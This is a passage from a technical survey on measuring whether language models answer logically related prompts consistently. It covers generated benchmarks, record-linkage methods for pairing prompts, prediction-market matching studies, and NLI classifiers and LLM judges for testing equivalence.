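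Simple arithmetic may account for much of that gap. The sets have about four questions each. If a set passes only when every answer is right, a model that answers 83% of questions correctly, with errors scattered at random, will pass about 0.83⁴, or 47%, of the sets. That is almost exactly GPT-4.1's score. Under that scoring rule, ordinary mistakes would be enough to explain the result, without a separate problem with consistency.

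*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* describes a narrower test that uses 3,200 groups of questions. It checks whether a model affirms the premises in separate queries and then denies a conclusion that follows from them. This design is less open to the same objection, because a wrong answer counts only if it conflicts with premises the model has affirmed.

### Generating statements as well as relations

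Chen et al. (2026) used a program to generate the statements in *LogiConBench*, a collection of 280,000 samples. The program starts with a statement p and adds related ones, such as "not p", "p and q" (which entails p) and "p or q" (which p entails). It expands each new statement in the same way to build a large network. Then it picks two to five nearby statements and works out which combinations of true and false they can have. Templates turn the formulas into English using random dictionary words, so p might become "The lamp is bitter."

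One example in the review version of the paper uses three statements: "p or not u", "p", and "s and not p". Five of their eight combinations of true and false are logically possible. The printed list of five includes an impossible one, in which p is true but "p or not u" is false, and omits a possible one, in which only "p or not u" is true. The error may affect only the printed example, but it shows that generated relations need checking too.

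The best models correctly classified a given combination as contradictory or not about 85–95% of the time. When the task was to list every possible combination, GPT-5 got the list exactly right 34% of the time on average, and most other models scored below 1%. These tasks measure how well a model reasons about consistency, not whether its own answers are consistent, since a model could miss one of five combinations without ever contradicting itself.

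### Groups of forecasting questions

Forecasting questions need deadlines and detailed criteria, which a logical formula does not supply. Paleka and colleagues therefore fix the logical structure in advance and have GPT-4o write the questions. From one question P, it writes a negation or a paraphrase. From two questions P and Q, it writes "P and Q" and "P or Q", whose probabilities must satisfy

F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q)

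If P has a probability of 0.4, Q has 0.3 and both together have 0.2, then "P or Q" must have 0.5.

Combining questions at random gives strange results, such as a question about SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so Paleka and colleagues use a language model to score 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and keep the top 200 for each check. Ordinary code sets the dates, for example by using the later of the two original dates.

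A second language-model call then checks each finished group and rejects it if the questions do not have the intended relation. For instance, it checks whether the detailed criteria of a supposed negation are the opposite of the original's. It also needs to catch mismatched deadlines. Suppose P has a June deadline and Q a December one, and GPT-4o writes "Will both happen by December?" If P's event happens in August and Q's in October, the answer to the combined question is yes, although the answer to P is no.

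OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting sites. On questions generated from news articles, it failed 52% and 53%. It failed fewer of the one-way consequence checks, 27% on the forecasting-site questions and 18% on the news questions.

It is unclear how many malformed groups survive the second call, because the main text gives no error rate for the accepted groups. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate below 5% for the recorded outcomes of their news questions, but that rate doesn't cover the logical relations between questions. Still, malformed groups are unlikely to explain most of o1-mini's failures. Even if 10 of every 100 paraphrase pairs were wrong and the model failed all 10, it would also have failed 46 of the 90 good pairs.

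### Asking for the correct and the incorrect options

A much simpler construction changes one word of the prompt. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) gave models a question with several possible answers and asked for the correct ones, then separately for the incorrect ones. The two lists should not overlap, and together they should cover all the options.

One question asked for the largest whole number n for which 101n² is at most 10,000, with options from 7 to 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9, but when asked for the incorrect options, it listed 9, 10 and 11. Including 9 contradicts its first answer. Leaving out 7 and 8 is easier to excuse, because both satisfy the inequality, though neither is the largest number that does.

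Ahn and Yin's score compares the options the model called correct with the ones it did not call incorrect. The score is 1 minus the overlap between the two lists, which is twice the number of shared options divided by the lists' combined length. In the example, the lists are {9} and {7, 8}, which share nothing, so the score is 1, the worst possible. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4 averaged 40 across three sets of problems and the small Llama 3 model averaged 80.

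These averages also count omissions, so they are not the percentage of answer pairs that contradict each other. For example, a model that picks 9 as correct and then lists only 7, 8 and 10 as incorrect scores 33 because it left out 11. GPT-4's score fell when the prompt included a sentence explaining that the incorrect options are all the options except the correct ones, so part of the effect probably comes from how the model understood the request.

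Ahn and Yin also ran both prompts five times and found that the average score barely changed. This does not rule out random variation in individual answers, because over thousands of questions even random answers would give a stable average.

### Rewordings that keep the correct answer

When questions have an answer key, a tester can use it to screen rewordings. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had one language model reword 1,500 problems, mostly in mathematics. The changes included a new tone, different names, a different order, and an invented setting such as an artist's studio. A second language model removed any version whose correct answer had changed. An average of about 20 versions of each problem remained.

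Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of one set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording but only 38.2% in every wording. Part of this range comes from the number of attempts. A model with a 95% chance of answering each of 20 versions correctly, independently of the others, would get all 20 right 36% of the time.

The worst-case score is also very sensitive to bad rewordings. If just 2% of the accepted versions had a different answer or lacked a necessary fact, about a third of the problems with 20 versions would include at least one bad version. One example in the paper may be a bad version. The original problem gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. The reworded version, which the paper prints in shortened form, opens by asking how much thinner the third book is than the second, a fact that the original stated.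 Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which is correct if the full version never supplies that fact.

Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models writing and screening the rewordings and scoring the answers. The share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one other fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. Most of that drop came when they replaced the screening and scoring models. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so the comparisons between models seem more reliable than the rates. They did not compare any of these automatic decisions with human judgment.

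### The price of construction

Formal rules give the most certain relations between prompts, but they often produce sentences that nobody would write. One LGMT rule adds a false statement to the conclusion, as in "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one." This rule caused the most failures, 37.5% on average. The failures are real if the model reads the sentence literally, but they are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary questions.

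Strong models may cope with stilted English better than this suggests. When GPT-4o rewrote 1,000 sets of LogiConBench statements in a more natural style, the large models' scores hardly changed, so the templates were not their main source of difficulty. The small models did worse on the rewritten statements.

Narrow coverage is harder to fix. Of LGMT's 3,091 pairs, 2,673 come from a single collection of logic problems, and Liu and colleagues used only three equivalences. No rule in either system would turn "land people on Mars" into "put humans on the Martian surface", because that equivalence depends on what the words mean. Paleka and colleagues showed that language models can write such rewordings, but unlike the rules, the models don't guarantee equivalence. To test the wordings people use, a tester has to collect existing questions and then work out which ones are equivalent.

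## Finding related prompts by record linkage

Record linkage is a family of statistical methods for deciding whether records with no shared identifier belong to the same person, using names, birth dates and other partial clues. For example, a hospital may have a record for "Jonathan Smyth" and an insurer one for "Jon Smith". A tester with a pool of existing prompts can treat each prompt as a record and look for pairs that ask the same question.

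The geneticist Howard Newcombe and his collaborators introduced the basic ideas of record linkage in 1959 (Haque and Mengersen, *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage*, 2020). In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* gave those ideas a mathematical form that many systems still use.

### Turning prompts into records

Exact matching works badly on messy records. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two files that list the same four people. Exact matching on first and last name finds only one of them, because of differences such as nicknames, hyphens, capital letters and misspellings.

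Prompts vary far more than names do, so the tester first extracts the parts that determine the correct answer. For example, the tester would extract the asset, the price and the deadline from "Will Bitcoin reach $200,000 by 30 June 2027?" and "Will the price of one bitcoin hit 200k before July 2027?"

| Field | What to compare | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The person, place, company or asset in question | Both concern Bitcoin |
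| Deadline | The last moment that counts | Both end with 30 June 2027 |
| Threshold | The number that the outcome must reach | Both use $200,000 |
| Polarity | Whether a yes means that the event happens or that it doesn't | In both, it happens |
| Embedding similarity | How close the two texts are overall | High |

The deadlines and thresholds match only after the tester has converted them to a common format. Two prompts that differ only in polarity may form a negation pair, so a difference in polarity does not rule a pair out.

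An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Embeddings help match wording that no field records, such as "reach" and "hit", but they are much less useful for separating equivalence from entailment. In their study of prediction markets, Gebele and Matthes found that the embeddings of markets related by one-way entailment were only slightly further apart than those of equivalent markets.

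### Comparing only plausible candidates

A pool of 10,000 prompts contains about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. Blocking reduces the number of pairs to compare by dividing the pool into groups and comparing only prompts in the same group. With 100 groups of 100 prompts, the number falls to 495,000. For records about people, Fellegi and Sunter suggested grouping by a code for how the surname sounds.

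Blocking treats every pair it separates as a non-link without comparing the prompts. This prevents some false links but misses some true ones. If the tester groups prompts by the name they mention, a question about Bitcoin is never compared with one about "the largest cryptocurrency". Grouping by deadline removes every pair in which one prompt says "by June" and the other "by December". The usual remedy is to block several times with different keys, such as entity and embedding similarity, and pool the candidate pairs.

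### Weighing the evidence from each field

Some agreements are better evidence than others. Two probabilities describe how much each field is worth. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when the two prompts really match. The second, u, is the probability that it agrees by chance when they do not. Fellegi and Sunter turn these into weights:

weight if the field agrees = log₂(m/u)

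weight if the field disagrees = log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

Because the logarithm has base 2, each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match. The following values are invented but plausible.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.98 | 0.10 | 3.29 | −5.49 |
| Deadline | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.25 | −4.00 |
| Threshold | 0.97 | 0.30 | 1.69 | −4.54 |

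If all three fields agree, the total weight is about 7.2, which multiplies the odds of a match by about 150. Whether this is enough depends on how common matches were to begin with:

odds after comparing = odds before comparing × 2^(total weight)

If 1 candidate in 1,000 is a match, the odds of a match before comparing are 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 150 gives about 0.15 to 1, a probability of about 13%. If blocking raises the share of matches to 1 in 20, the same agreement gives odds of about 7.9 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

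That improvement comes only from blocking on new information, such as the topic. If the tester blocks on the entity instead, every remaining pair agrees on the entity, so that field no longer adds any weight. The probability for a pair that also agrees on the other two fields is still 13%.

Even when blocking uses new information, the tester has to re-estimate u within the blocks, because prompts on one topic often mention the same names. If unrelated prompts in a block share an entity 40% of the time instead of 10%, the 89% falls to 66%.

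Agreement on a rare value should count for more than agreement on a common one. If only 1 in 1,000 unrelated pairs shares the name of a small political party, agreement on that name is worth 9.9 points instead of 3.3.

Embedding similarity is a number rather than a simple agreement or disagreement. *An Improved Chinese String Comparator for Bloom Filter Based Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* describes a solution by the statistician William Winkler, which divides the scale into bands and gives each band its own m and u. For example, if 60% of matches but 1% of other pairs have a similarity above 0.9, a pair in that band scores log₂(60), or 5.9 points.

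### Estimating m and u

The most direct way to estimate m is to label a sample of pairs by hand and count how often each field agrees among the matches. A random sample of candidate pairs is usually good enough to estimate u, since nearly all of them are unrelated.

Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates both without labels. The tester starts with a guess, for instance that 5% of candidate pairs are matches, and that each of three fields agrees in 90% of matches and 10% of other pairs. The expectation step uses this guess to compute the probability that each pair is a match. In this example, the probability is 97% for pairs that agree on all three fields, 32% for pairs that agree on two, and 0.6% for pairs that agree on one.

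The maximization step then counts each pair as that fraction of a match and calculates new values. If the fractions add up to 500 over all pairs and to 450 over the pairs with the same deadline, the new m for the deadline is 0.90. The leftover fractions give the new u in the same way. The program repeats the two steps until the values barely change.

EM finds the two groups of pairs that best explain the pattern of agreements, but those groups may not correspond to "equivalent" and "not equivalent". They may instead be "about the same event" and "about different events". A tester still needs some hand-labeled pairs to find out what the groups represent.

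Even for records about people, a handful of fields may not be enough to link them accurately. *FlexRL* (Robach, van de Wiel and Hof, 2026) compared several software packages on simulated files of 250 and 300 records, with 200 people in common and four fields to match on. Linking every pair that agreed on all four fields found 59% of the true links, but 41% of the links it made were false. The package fastLink, which uses EM, found 51% of the true links, and 30% of its links were false.

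Their own package did better, finding 57% with 18% false, but they had simulated the data from a model similar to the package's. The package also assumes that each record has at most one match in the other file. A pool of prompts violates that assumption whenever it contains several rewordings of the same question.

### Two thresholds, with manual review between them

Fellegi and Sunter's rule ranks pairs by weight and sets two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person reviews the rest. They proved that, for any chosen limits on false and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review.

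Suppose blocking leaves 20,000 candidates, of which 1,000 are matches. The values of m and u above give the following expected results.

| Fields that agree | Total weight | Decision | Matches | Non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 7.2 | Link | 903 | 114 |
| Two | −1.6 to 1.0 | Review | 94 | 1,748 |
| One or none | −5.3 or lower | Reject | 3 | 17,138 |

A reviewer would have to read 1,842 pairs to recover 94 matches. A hospital may need to do that, because each missed link could leave a patient's history incomplete. A consistency test doesn't need every true pair, so its reviewers should first check the 1,017 automatic links, 114 of which (11%) are false.

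People often choose thresholds partly by inspection. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* describes a team that tried thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 on hospital records, reviewed the extra links by hand, and settled on 21.5. In their system, agreement on sex added only 0.85 points to a pair's score, while agreement on the patient's NHS number added 16.5. Prompts have no field like an NHS number, so a tester has to rely on several weaker fields.

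Haque and Mengersen warn that manual review is expensive and may still not identify the correct link. Two hospital records may not contain enough information to show whether they describe the same person. Reviewers of prompts have an advantage because the meaning of two prompts is in their text and terms.

### Fields that overlap

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, both among matches and among non-matches. Sayers and colleagues point out that this is often false for records about people, since people with the same postcode are likely to live on the same street.

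The same problem is worse for prompts. Two questions about the same election nearly always share a deadline, whatever they ask. Embedding similarity overlaps with every other field because the embedding reflects the names, dates and numbers in the text.

Suppose a tester adds embedding similarity to the worked example, with an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.10. When the similarity is high, the formula raises the probability of a match from 89% to 99%. But non-matching prompts that share an entity, a deadline and a threshold will usually have similar embeddings too. If high similarity is as common among them as among matching prompts, the embedding adds no information and the true probability is still 89%.

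Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would tolerate such overlap as long as the records held enough identifying information, although the weights would no longer correspond to probabilities. If they are right, a tester can still use the weights to rank the candidates and read the best ones. But estimating how many links are true requires a hand-checked sample, because the 99% can't be relied on for that.

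### Match scores have no direction

A match score is the same whichever prompt comes first, but entailment can run in only one direction. A yes to "Will Bitcoin reach $200,000 by June?" entails a yes to "Will Bitcoin reach $200,000 by December?" The ordinary score treats the different deadlines as a disagreement and cuts the total weight from 7.2 to about 1. Even if 1 in 20 candidates is a match, the probability of a match drops to 9%. The prompts are not equivalent, but a tester who discarded them would lose a usable consequence pair.

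To find such pairs, the tester has to record how the deadlines and thresholds are ordered, not just whether they match. One prompt then entails another if both concern the same entity and kind of event with the same polarity, and if the first prompt's deadline and threshold are each at least as strict as the second's. For example, reaching $200,000 by June entails reaching $150,000 by December. But if the deadlines are swapped, neither prompt entails the other, because one has the stricter threshold and the other has the stricter deadline.

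Which deadline is stricter depends on the verb:

- For "reach $200,000 by", the earlier date is stricter.
- For "stay below $200,000 until", the later date is stricter.
- For "be above $200,000 on", neither date is stricter, because the price can rise and fall in between.

A program that sorts only by date will therefore reverse some entailments and add false ones. The tester should record the direction of entailment for each type of event before generating pairs.

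### How one false link spreads

If prompt A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. A tester can therefore join ten rewordings of one question into a cluster with only nine links and get 45 equivalent pairs without checking each one separately.

Merging linked prompts into clusters also spreads errors from false links. Suppose two clusters of ten prompts each contain 45 true pairs, for a total of 90. One false link joins them into a cluster of 20 with 190 pairs, of which 100 (53%) are false, because each prompt in one group is now paired with all ten in the other. If the tester had used only the directly linked pairs, the error would have affected one pair.

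Lenient judgements make such mergers more likely. A reader might accept "before 2027" as equivalent to "by 2027", and "by 2027" as equivalent to "by the end of 2027". Each judgement is understandable because "by 2027" is ambiguous, but the first and last deadlines are a year apart.

The safest protection is to judge every pair in a cluster separately before using it. It takes less work to look for groups joined by only a single link. In the example, 100 pairs have one prompt from each group, and the matching method directly linked only one. If all the prompts were versions of the same question, the method should have linked many more.

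### A search through 102,275 market events

The largest worked example comes from prediction markets. In January 2026, Gebele and Matthes published a search of 102,275 events on ten platforms, looking for markets that pay out in the same circumstances despite different wording. Their method has the same main stages as record linkage (blocking, a similarity score and a final decision), but it does not use Fellegi-Sunter weights.

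Comparing every event with every other would have taken about five billion comparisons. Gebele and Matthes compared two markets only if they met three conditions:

- They were on different platforms.
- A language model had put them in the same one of 20 topic categories.
- Their trading periods overlapped.

These filters typically left about 10,000 candidates for each market. Gebele and Matthes then computed an embedding from each market's title, description, possible outcomes and available rules, and kept the 20 nearest candidates.

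Language models made the final decision in two passes. In the first, a model received one market with its list of candidates and picked out any that seemed equivalent or narrower. This pass was meant to miss as few as possible. In the second, a model compared the remaining pairs in detail, including their data sources, cutoff times and conditions. The whole run used about 200 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 2,000 per event.

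About 6% of the events were related to at least one event on another platform. Gebele and Matthes found 1,501 equivalence classes, each a group of markets on the same proposition, with 6,709 equivalence relations among them. They found another 6,421 relations in which one market entails another.

The distinction can be hard to draw, as with the most heavily traded question, who would win the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket settled its market when the news networks called the result, and Kalshi settled on the inauguration. Gebele and Matthes treat a win on Kalshi as entailing a win on Polymarket, because a candidate who takes office will normally have won the networks' call, while one who wins the call might never take office. They concede in a footnote that the networks could call the race for the loser, so strictly neither market entails the other.

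Before the networks made their call, the two prices differed by an average of about 3 cents on a contract that pays $1. Someone who linked the markets as equivalent would count the whole gap as inconsistency, although part of it may reflect the difference between the questions.

### How far to trust the links

Gebele and Matthes report that the filters kept 100% of the validated relations and that the 20 nearest neighbors included 99.9% of the verified ones. These figures probably overstate recall, because a pair that the pipeline never examined had little chance of being verified. If the topic classifier put one wording of a question under "Economics & Policy" and another under "Governance & Policy", the pipeline dropped the pair at the start.

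The figure for neighbors is the more convincing of the two. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the relations ranked below 16th place, so probably few ranked below 20th. A tester could check recall more directly by adding known rewordings to the pool and counting how many the pipeline finds.

Their false-positive figure is harder to interpret. They report that the final stage brought the false-positive rate below 2%, but this cannot mean 2% of all unrelated candidates. Twenty neighbors for each event make at least a million different pairs, and 2% of those would be 20,000, more than all the relations they found. The figure may instead be a percentage of the pairs that reached the last pass, or of the accepted links. A consistency test needs the percentage of accepted links that are false. If that were 2%, about 134 of the 6,709 equivalences would be false.

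For validation, one person labeled two samples of 1,000 pairs. Agreement was almost perfect on one sample, but this was easy to achieve because nearly all of its pairs were unrelated. The other sample came from the final stage and included harder cases. Agreement there had a kappa of 0.94, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

That is a strong result, but the labels came from only one annotator, so we don't know whether a second careful reader would have given the same ones. Any mistake that the annotator and the pipeline share also counts as agreement, as happened with the New York weather markets.

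That mistake may come from the instructions for the second pass, which include "alternate but standard data sources" in a list of differences to ignore, since two official weather stations fit that description.

Under another of these instructions, a yes/no market counts as equivalent to a multiple-choice market if one of the choices corresponds to the yes. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reuse the links as prompt pairs, because "Will Trump win?" and "Will Harris win?" both match "Who will win the election?" It doesn't harm a trader who then lines up the individual outcomes, but a tester who merged the links into a cluster would pair Trump's victory with Harris's and expect equal probabilities. Splitting every multiple-choice question into yes/no questions before matching prevents this.

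### Two searches within Polymarket

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) searched only Polymarket for related markets. They compared only markets with the same topic and end date, which excluded every pair with different deadlines.

They had a language model list every combination of outcomes that could occur, rather than judge the relation directly. Two unrelated markets with three outcomes each allow nine combinations, so a shorter list means one market limits the other. They first tried this on single markets, in which exactly one outcome can be true, and the model produced a correct list for 101 of 128. It did poorly with long lists, so for larger markets they kept the four most traded outcomes and combined the rest into a fifth.

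The largest group was political markets that ended on the day of the 2024 US election. Saguillo and colleagues ran all 46,360 pairs through the model, and based on the model's lists, 1,576 were dependent. A program then searched each of these pairs for sets of outcomes in the two markets that always came true together, and 374 pairs passed. The researchers read all 374 and kept 13.

Of the pairs that passed the automatic checks, 97% were false links. The model had often linked similar but distinct contests, such as the popular vote and the Electoral College, or the Senate and the House. In other cases, the linked events were only weakly related, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency.

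Yet the automatic steps had wrongly accepted only 361 of more than 46,000 unrelated pairs, or 0.8%. This small error rate still produced 28 false links for every true one because true pairs were extremely rare, only about 1 in 3,600 if the search missed few of them. A low false-positive rate therefore doesn't show that most links are true.

Duplicates should be more common across platforms, where Gebele and Matthes looked, than on a single platform that controls which markets it lists. Saguillo and colleagues also used a definition that excluded one-way entailments, so some pairs they rejected might still suit a consequence check. They traced 1,469 invalid pairs to eight ambiguous markets, which suggests that removing a few unclear prompts before matching can prevent a large share of the errors.

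Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025), in *Semantic Trading*, searched for a looser relation. They grouped heavily traded Polymarket questions into clusters of about ten by embedding similarity. A language model then proposed pairs in each cluster that were likely to have the same or opposite outcomes. Its proposals were right 51% to 73% of the time on average, depending on the month.

Capponi and colleagues counted a proposed link as right if the actual outcomes matched it, so those percentages do not measure whether the links were true. If 80% of markets resolve as no, two unrelated markets will have the same outcome 68% of the time, and a system that always answers "same" would score 68% without finding any real relation.

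The printed proposals show the same problem. One pairs a US tariff on alcohol from the European Union with EU tariffs on the US, on the grounds that the EU would probably retaliate. Retaliation is a reasonable forecast, but neither event guarantees the other.

Another proposal treats "Will Trump increase tariffs on Canada before May?" and "Will Trump remove tariff on Canada before May?" as opposites. But Trump could have done neither, or could have raised the tariffs in March and removed them in April. A forecaster who gave each question a 20% chance would be coherent but would fail a negation check, which requires the two probabilities to add up to 100%.

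## Testing equivalence with inference classifiers and language-model judges

A search for related prompts can return mostly false candidates, as Saguillo and colleagues found on Polymarket. Because there may be thousands of candidates to check, testers usually screen them with software first. They use either a small classifier trained to recognize entailment or a general language model prompted to judge whether two prompts are equivalent.

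### Entailment in both directions

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, called the premise, entails another, called the hypothesis. An NLI classifier is usually a small language model trained on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs. People labeled each pair "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", though they often disagreed. The classifier takes both texts together and returns a probability for each label.

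Suppose the premise is "SpaceX will land people on Mars in 2028" and the hypothesis is "SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030". A good classifier puts most of the probability on entailment. If the tester swaps the two sentences, the right label is neutral, because the first landing could come in 2029.

The order matters, so the tester runs the classifier twice on each pair.

| Does the first entail the second? | Does the second entail the first? | Use the pair as |
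|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A paraphrase pair |
| Yes | No | A consequence pair, from first to second |
| No | Yes | A consequence pair, from second to first |
| No | No | Neither |

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the two-way test in 2023 to group a model's answers by meaning. If ten answers to one question fall into many groups, the model's uncertainty is probably high. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict version of the test, which requires entailment in both directions.

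The "contradiction" label is too weak a test for negation pairs. "Argentina will win the 2030 World Cup" contradicts "Brazil will win the 2030 World Cup", but a third team may win, so the two probabilities need not add up to 1. It is safer to negate one statement and test whether the result is equivalent to the other.

### Choosing a threshold

The classifier returns a probability, so the tester must decide how high it has to be. The scores below are invented.

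| Compared with "SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030" | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| "SpaceX will put humans on the Martian surface before 2030" | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| "SpaceX will land people on Mars by the end of 2030" | 0.98 | 0.70 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both pairs pass as equivalent, though the second is a false link. At 0.8, only the true paraphrase passes. At 0.9, the true paraphrase passes in one direction but fails in the other, so the tester would wrongly classify it as a consequence pair. To count as a consequence pair, a pair should have a clearly low reverse score, not just one below the threshold. A person can read the pairs whose reverse scores fall in between.

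Some systems average the two scores instead of testing each one. The second pair averages 0.84, which would pass a threshold of 0.8 even though the entailment holds in only one direction.

A threshold that works well for one kind of text may work badly for another. McCabe and colleagues also grouped answers whose embeddings lay within a set distance of each other. On questions that drew answers with several different meanings, widening that distance from 0.05 to 0.15 cut agreement with a human annotator from 82% of pairs to 66%. The tester should choose the threshold using labeled pairs of the same kind of text as the test, then measure its errors on other pairs, because a threshold usually looks better on the pairs used to choose it.

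### Turning questions into statements

Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers are trained on statements, but most prompts are questions or instructions. The question "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" is neither true nor false, so the training labels do not define what it entails. A classifier will still score a pair of questions, but nothing in its training makes that score reliable.

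The usual solution is to first convert each yes/no question into the statement that a yes would assert, here "SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030". The consequence check depends on whether one such statement entails another.

Other prompts take more care to turn into statements. "Who won the 2024 election?" can become "Person X won the 2024 election", with the same placeholder in both of the prompts being compared. "Someone won the 2024 election" would not work, because "Did someone win the 2024 election?" is a different question that becomes the same statement. An instruction can become a statement about the response, such as "The response is under 50 words long".

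Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, similarly joined each question and its answer into one affirmative sentence to check the answer against a passage. They had an NLI model test whether the passage entailed the sentence, but a prompted language model did better. They also used a language model instead of an NLI classifier to compare continuations of unfinished passages, because NLI models are trained on complete sentences.

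### Measured failures on answers

Nearly all measurements of two-way entailment concern answers, because people developed it to group answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) builds several sets of answer pairs to find where the standard tools fail.

One set was built by sampling 20 answers to each question, keeping those that a language model had marked correct, and pairing the shortest with the longest. For example, "Charles Darwin." might be paired with a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. Across 1,000 such pairs, the average entailment probability in the two directions was 0.29.

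That low score is partly correct, because the longer answer includes a date that the shorter one lacks, so the shorter one does not entail it. The two are equivalent only as answers to the question of who wrote the book. But the longer answer does entail the shorter one, and the classifier often missed this. Since the average over both directions was 0.29, the average score for the longer answer entailing the shorter one was at most 0.58.

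In another set, Hoche and colleagues paired a full sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris", with the bare answer "Paris". The average score was 0.27.

Embeddings failed in the opposite way, giving contradictory answers high similarity scores. Hoche and colleagues had a language model change only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, for example by making Alfred Wallace the author of *The Origin of Species*. The average embedding similarity between the original and altered answers was 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Each pair shares nearly all its words, and the embedding reflects the shared words more than the changed fact.

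Low scores on equivalent answers produce missed links. To count the false links that the two-way test lets through, someone has to read the pairs it accepts. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) applied the test to 297,463 pairs of short answers to trivia and search questions, and the classifier merged 9,812 of them. One person read a random 200 of the merged pairs and found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. "Yale" and "Yale University" were a fair match, but the classifier also merged "kiwano" with "kiwi", which are different fruits. Ten of the 16 errors were pairs of short names like these.

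Chejarla used an unusually small classifier to save time, and believed that a larger one would avoid most of these errors, which is plausible but untested. The audit also did not cover missed links, because nobody read the pairs that the classifier did not link.

McCabe and colleagues measured both kinds of error on POTATO, a set of 131 questions with several right answers each, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and one person grouped the answers by meaning. The table gives the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with that person.

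| Method | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers all meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier, both directions | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, both directions | 84% | 80% |
| Embeddings within 0.05 | 82% | 77% |
| Embeddings within 0.15 | 66% | 76% |

In the last column, every pair is equivalent, so every disagreement is a missed link. The classifier missed 11% of these pairs, and GPT-4o-mini missed 20%, although it had written the answers itself. The other column mixes false and missed links, so it does not show what share of the accepted pairs are not equivalent. If a question had many different answers, a method that never linked anything would agree with the person most of the time.

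### What carries over to prompts

These studies measured error rates for answers, so the rates should not be quoted for prompts. The causes of these errors are more general, though some matter more than others for prompts.

The embedding result applies most directly here. "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" and the same question with 2035 differ in one number, so an embedding will almost certainly place them close together, as happened with Gebele and Matthes's prediction markets.

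The effect of extra detail should carry over as well. "What is 15% of 80?" and "Anna's meal cost $80 and she wants to leave a 15% tip. How much is the tip?" have the same correct answer, but the second introduces Anna and a meal. A classifier that treats every added detail as new information will reject the pair. It would then miss equivalent pairs mainly where a prompt includes a story or some background.

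Classifiers probably confuse short names less often in prompts, since a full question gives them more context than a single word does. The problem with bare answers rarely arises with prompts, except those typed like search terms.

Hoche and colleagues also trained a replacement for the standard tools, an encoder that places correct answers to a question close together and wrong answers to the same question far away. It gave the short and long answers a similarity of 0.80 and the contradictory ones 0.45. Wrong answers to the same question made much better training examples than answers to other questions, because the encoder could tell answers to other questions apart by topic alone. Someone training a classifier on prompts should likewise include near misses, such as the same question with a different deadline or data source.

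### Asking a language model

An equivalence judge is a language model prompted to decide whether two prompts ask the same thing. The judge's own prompt can be very short. McCabe and colleagues gave the judge a question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second. The judge had to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". As with a classifier, the tester asks twice, once in each order.

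The tester would give the judge both prompts with their full terms and ask whether their correct answers could differ in any possible case. Asking the judge to describe such a case is better than asking for a yes or no, because a person can quickly check the description.

A language-model judge can read questions and instructions without conversion. Unlike an NLI classifier, it can also follow rules about which differences matter. For example, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes a judge prompted to look for reversed sentiment and for hedges that soften a negative statement. But a judge will also follow a bad rule, which may be what happened with the New York weather markets.

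### How precise are equivalence judges?

Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test, using difficult pairs, in *SPARTA*, a study of models that mark a described object in a picture. They collected 310 pairs of original and reworded descriptions, mostly from methods that search for a wording on which the model fails. They labeled by hand which rewordings were valid, then compared two language models' judgments with these labels.

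| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, yes/no question | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3, five-point scale | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3, five-point scale and filters | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Nemotron, yes/no question | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron, yes/no question and filters | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The five-point prompt included ten examples and defined only the best and worst scores. A pair passed only if it scored 5. One filter removed rewordings that changed the capitalization or final punctuation, and the other removed pairs with an embedding similarity below 0.825.

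The recall figures imply that 111 of the 310 pairs were valid. With the yes/no question, Qwen3 accepted about 223 pairs, so about 116 of those were invalid. A typical mistake was accepting a riddle-like rewording that replaced "the sauce" with a long description of something fairly liquid that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. That description could also fit oil or dressing.

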